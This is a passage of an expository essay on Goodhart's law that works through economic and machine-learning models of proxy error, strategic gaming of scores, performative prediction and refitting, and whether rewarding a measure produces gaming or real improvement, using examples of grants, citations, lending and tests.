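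Now suppose the qualities run evenly from 0 to 0.9, and 100 of the 1,000 scores are errors, drawn at random between 0 and 1. At least one of these almost certainly exceeds 0.9, so the top-scoring option nearly always has an erroneous score, and its average quality is 0.45. With a typical proxy, taking the top scorer is therefore no better or worse on average than picking at random. It would be worse if the errors favoured bad options.

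Maier and colleagues go from saying that failures can exist to saying that they are typical, without using such a distribution. They point out that a trained model never quite satisfies its objective, because it can't represent every function, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution. This makes some error practically certain, but not a catastrophic one. In the example with a single wrong score, an error is certain, but the chance of a catastrophe is about one in a million.

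## People who change their behaviour because they are scored

Selecting papers by score does not change the expected quality of a paper with a given score. But if the fund head announces her rule in advance, authors can respond to it, and the expected quality of a paper that scores 80 may change. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave such responses to future work. Manheim and Garrabrant classify them as adversarial or causal failures, and economists and computer scientists have built several models of them, all closely related to the Lucas critique.

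### A grant that depends on citations

The simplest case of a model by Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, shows how this works. Suppose the fund head gives every author a grant and wants its size to match the quality of the author's work, G, which has variance 1. She sees only a citation count x, and she sets the grant to her estimate of quality,

M = b·x + constant

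where b is the weight she gives to citations. Before the scheme, x equals G exactly, so the best weight seems to be 1.

Authors can campaign for citations. Adding an amount a costs an author a²/(2γ), where γ is her gaming ability, and raises her grant by ba. She stops when the cost of a little more, a/γ, equals b. She therefore adds bγ, and her citation count becomes

x = G + bγ

Let γ also have variance 1 and be independent of quality. Once the constant has taken care of the averages, the error is ξ = b²γ − (1 − b)G, and its average square is

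(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences in quality. The second comes from campaigning, and it grows quickly as the weight rises because authors campaign more and the results of their campaigning count for more.

| Weight b | Correlation of citations with quality | Best weight for the resulting data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
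| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the fund head uses the weight of 1 that she learned from the old data, she does no better than by ignoring citations and giving everyone the average grant. Refitting to the new data gives a weight of 0.5. Authors campaign less at that weight, so the next refit gives 0.8, and after more rounds she arrives at 0.68, the only weight that matches the data it produces. But she would do best by keeping the weight fixed at 0.59.

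This is a fair model of Goodhart's sentence, though, as usual, the regularity weakens without disappearing. It does not support Campbell's claim that the goal gets worse, because campaigning takes effort but does not change the quality of the authors' work.

The loss of accuracy comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If every author has the same γ, they all add the same number of citations, so the fund head can subtract that number in the constant, keep the weight at 1, and make no error.

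### When everyone games alike

Goodhart himself co-wrote a paper on the case where everyone faces the same costs of gaming the score, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In it, a statistician fits a linear equation to honest historical data and publishes it. Future applicants then inflate their features to get a better prediction, and she knows what this costs them.

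Suppose it costs ca²/2 to add a to a feature. Everyone then adds slope/c, which inflates every prediction by slope²/c. With a slope of 2 and c = 1, everyone adds 2 and the predictions are 4 too high. The statistician can keep the slope and lower the intercept by 4, and her predictions are then exactly those she would have made from honest data. (Ridge regression, a common method that limits the sum of squared slopes, also limits this inflation, but it doesn't remove it.)

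If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate a feature, they all inflate it by the same percentage, and she has to change the slope instead. For a positive slope and quadratic costs, the new slope solves

old slope = new slope + (new slope)²/c

If the old slope is 2 and c = 1, the new slope is 1. Everyone doubles the feature, so halving its weight makes the predictions correct.

Hennessy and Goodhart note that this equation may have no solution when the slope is negative. Suppose the feature is the number of errors in a paper, and c = 1. A penalty of p per error makes authors hide a share p of their errors, so the penalty per true error is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If honest data imply a penalty of 2 per true error, no published penalty will achieve it.

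Where a correction exists, the old equation fails but the measure is as good as before. People still spend resources on gaming it, however. In the first example, each person spends 2 on inflating the feature and gains nothing on balance, but if one person stopped while the others continued, the prediction for her would fall by 4. A statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to reduce this waste, though she may do so by accident if she averages two models. If each model has a slope of 2 on a different feature, the average has a slope of 1 on both, and each person spends 1 instead of 2.

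Computer scientists study the same problem for yes-or-no decisions under the name strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes their set-up as one in which people change their features in response to a published classifier whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, and a person's original features determine her true quality.

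Suppose authors whose work scores 60 or more deserve a grant, a grant is worth 5 to any author, and each extra point costs 1. If the fund head sets the bar at 60, everyone who starts at 55 or above gets a grant. If she sets it at 65, all the deserving authors get one and nobody else does (assuming that those who would just break even bother to try), but deserving authors who start below 65 have to raise their scores first. Now suppose each point costs only 0.5 for half the authors, so that they can climb 10 points. No single bar works any more, because a bar of 65 admits anyone in this half who starts at 55 or above, while a bar of 70 shuts out deserving authors in the other half who start below 65.

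The per-point costs in this example belong to the class that Hardt and colleagues allow. Gamba and Hennesy point out in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* that this class excludes quadratic costs, so the results for strategic classification don't automatically carry over to the citation model.

Gamba and Hennesy also show that more gaming can mean less error. In one of their models, a borrower either adds a fixed amount to a feature or leaves it alone, depending on a private cost. If a share p of borrowers add 1, independently of everything else, they add p(1 − p) to the feature's variance. This is 0.25 when half of them do it, 0.09 when 90% do, and zero when all do. If the feature predicts repayment well, a lender may therefore do best to publish a slope above the honest one. All borrowers then inflate the feature, and the lender lowers the intercept to compensate.

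They also prove that one kind of regularity holds under any pressure. If a feature has no value for predicting default in honest data, it still has none after borrowers have manipulated it, even if the lender mistakenly rewards it. This result assumes that the cost of manipulation is unrelated to the risk of default. If the feature has some value and the lender publishes the coefficients estimated from honest data, a new estimate from the manipulated data has a lower intercept, a lower slope or both.

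### Committing to a smaller weight

In the citation example, the best weight is below the self-consistent one, and Frankel and Kartik prove that this holds generally in their model. The fund head's error is the sum of what she can't learn from the citations, whatever weight she gives them, and what she loses by using a weight other than the best one for the data. The first part is b²/(1 + b²) in the example.

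At the self-consistent weight, the second part is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in b hardly affects it. The first part falls as soon as she lowers b, because authors campaign less, so some reduction must help. Lowering b from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the first part from 0.32 to 0.26 and raises the second from 0 to 0.03.

This argument covers only small reductions. Frankel and Kartik prove in Proposition 2 that the best weight is unique, positive and below every positive self-consistent weight, provided quality and gaming ability are not perfectly correlated. They assume that the rule and the responses are linear and that the fund head cares only about matching grants to quality.

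When quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least 79% of the self-consistent one, however strong the gaming. The recommended reduction can be much larger when the worst candidates game the most, as in an online shop where sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews. If the correlation between quality and gaming ability is −0.99 and sellers respond 0.26 times as strongly as the authors did, the only self-consistent weight is about 3.5, with an error of 0.69. The best weight is about 1.6, with an error of 0.01.

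Here the fake reviews mostly shrink the gap between good and bad products without changing their order, and a weight above 1 widens it again. But at a weight of 3.5, sellers buy so many reviews that the gap almost disappears. Underweighting the data therefore means using less than the self-consistent weight, and the right weight can still be higher than the one learned from honest data.

The advice is hard to follow because, after the fund head sets the weight to 0.59, her data will show that 0.74 would have been more accurate, and she has to keep 0.59 anyway. A large search company might manage this, but a bank with many competitors probably can't, because it would lose business to banks that used all the information. Frankel and Kartik extrapolate that colleges admit students less accurately the more they compete, since no single college has much influence on how students prepare for tests.

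The result can also reverse if the fund head values γ as well as G, perhaps because an author who is good at campaigning for citations is also good at getting her findings used. In the citation example, the best weight is above the self-consistent one once γ makes up more than 38% of what the fund head wants to match. The same can happen if what people do to raise the measure is useful in itself, as when students learn something by studying for a test.

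### Refitting until nothing changes

Many organisations refit their model whenever it stops working, rather than correcting for gaming or committing to a weight. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study when this repeated refitting settles on a stable model. Their framework covers any prediction that affects what it predicts, including cases where nobody games anything. For example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it considers her risky, and the high rate makes her more likely to default.

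They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, and optimal if no other model has a smaller error on its own data. In the citation example, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a unique stable model if

ε < c/β

Here ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The constant c (γ in the paper) is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the loss's gradient changes with the model or the data.

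The proof compares the distance between any two models with the distance between the models that would replace them after refitting. The second distance is at most εβ/c times the first. If this factor is 0.5, each round of refitting at least halves the distance to the stable model.

Suppose the quantity being predicted has average 1 + εθ when the prediction is θ, and the loss is half the squared error, so that c = β = 1. Refitting replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For ε = 0.5, the predictions go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2. For ε = 1.5, they go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and grow without bound.

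A stable model may not exist if the data change abruptly in response to the model. For example, a traffic app might forecast the chance of a jam on one road. If the forecast is 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise, they take it and it jams. An app that refits every day will alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%.

Refitting can also fail in the citation model when a stable weight does exist. Let campaigning be m times as effective, so that x = G + mbγ. The refitted weight is then 1/(1 + m²b²). If m is below 2, the weights settle. If m is 3, the stable weight is 0.40, but a fund head who starts from 1 ends up swinging between 0.87 and 0.13. In the rounds with the higher weight her squared error is 5.2, five times what it would be if she ignored citations. (The theorem doesn't directly apply here, because squared error isn't smooth in the required sense when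 citation counts have no upper limit.)

One remedy is to refit on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a broader class of problems. In the example with m = 3, it is enough to subtract each round's average and then pool the last two rounds. The weight then settles at 0.40.

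The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same condition for plain refitting as in 2020 and adds that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. This does not prove that refitting must then fail. Perdomo and colleagues show only that, for each assumption, one can construct a case in which dropping it prevents convergence.

These theorems qualify Goodhart's sentence. The regularity in the old data breaks, but after enough rounds a new one may form that continues to hold when it is used. Another theorem shows that the stable and optimal models are close when ε is small compared with the curvature c.

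However, "optimal" refers only to accuracy. In a lending version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, half of the applicants look risky, and 70% of them would default if the bank's predictions had no effect, compared with 30% of the others. Each percentage point that a prediction lies above or below 50% pushes the actual default rate 0.2 points in the same direction. For the risky group, the stable model predicts 75%, and 75% default. The optimal model predicts 83%, and 77% default. Its squared error is smaller (0.183 against 0.188) because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The bank has improved its measure of success partly by causing more defaults among its risky customers.

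### Gaming or improvement

An author who wants a bigger grant might also do better research. Miller and colleagues separate the two responses by asking what happens to the true outcome. A scoring rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average outcome, and otherwise they say that it encourages gaming. (By this definition, a rule that nobody responds to encourages gaming.)

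In their running example, a software company screens applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Suppose contributions and skill are both normal with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An extra unit of contributions raises skill by 0.8 if contributing makes people more skilled, but has no effect on skill if skilled people simply contribute more. The data look the same in both cases, so the company can't use them to tell whether rewarding contributions would produce better programmers.

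Miller and colleagues prove that a method for finding scoring rules that encourage improvement can also be used to find which way causation runs. The method must take any data distribution and any costs, and either return such a rule or correctly report that none exists. The theorem also assumes that whenever one variable directly causes another, some way of changing the first raises the second on average. Anyone who knows which variables are directly linked can then find the direction of causation for each link by using the method once.

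To test the link between contributions and skill, for example, they make skill the outcome and set the costs so that people can change only their contributions. If contributions cause skill, a suitable rule exists and the method must return one. If skill causes contributions, no rule can work and the method must report failure. Either result shows which causes the other, which generally can't be determined from data collected without intervening.

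Miller and colleagues conclude that any successful attempt to encourage improvement must have solved a causal problem along the way, which is slightly too strong. Their proof relies on a method's reports of failure as much as its successes, so it applies only to a method that is right every time. A company that correctly guesses that contributions build skill has encouraged improvement without solving a causal problem. It could also find out by experiment, and Miller and colleagues say that their results don't make the problem computationally hard. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) lists later methods that learn the causal relationships from how people respond to successive scoring rules, or that add assumptions about the causal structure.

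It would be a mistake to conclude that one should reward only causes. Suppose studying increases a pupil's knowledge one for one, and knowledge raises her test score. The school rewards the score, which has no effect on knowledge. Let s be the change in how much she studies and t the total change in her score, including what she gains from cramming, and let the cost to her be

s² − st + t²/2

The middle term means that raising the score takes less effort if she also studies. She chooses s and t to maximise t minus this effort, which gives s = 1 and t = 2. Her knowledge rises by 1, although the school rewarded only her score.

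If the sign of the middle term is positive, studying and cramming compete for her time, like the tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. She then chooses s = −1 and t = 2, and her knowledge falls by 1. Every pupil responds in the same way, so they all know less, but the test score predicts knowledge exactly as well as before once the school adjusts the intercept.
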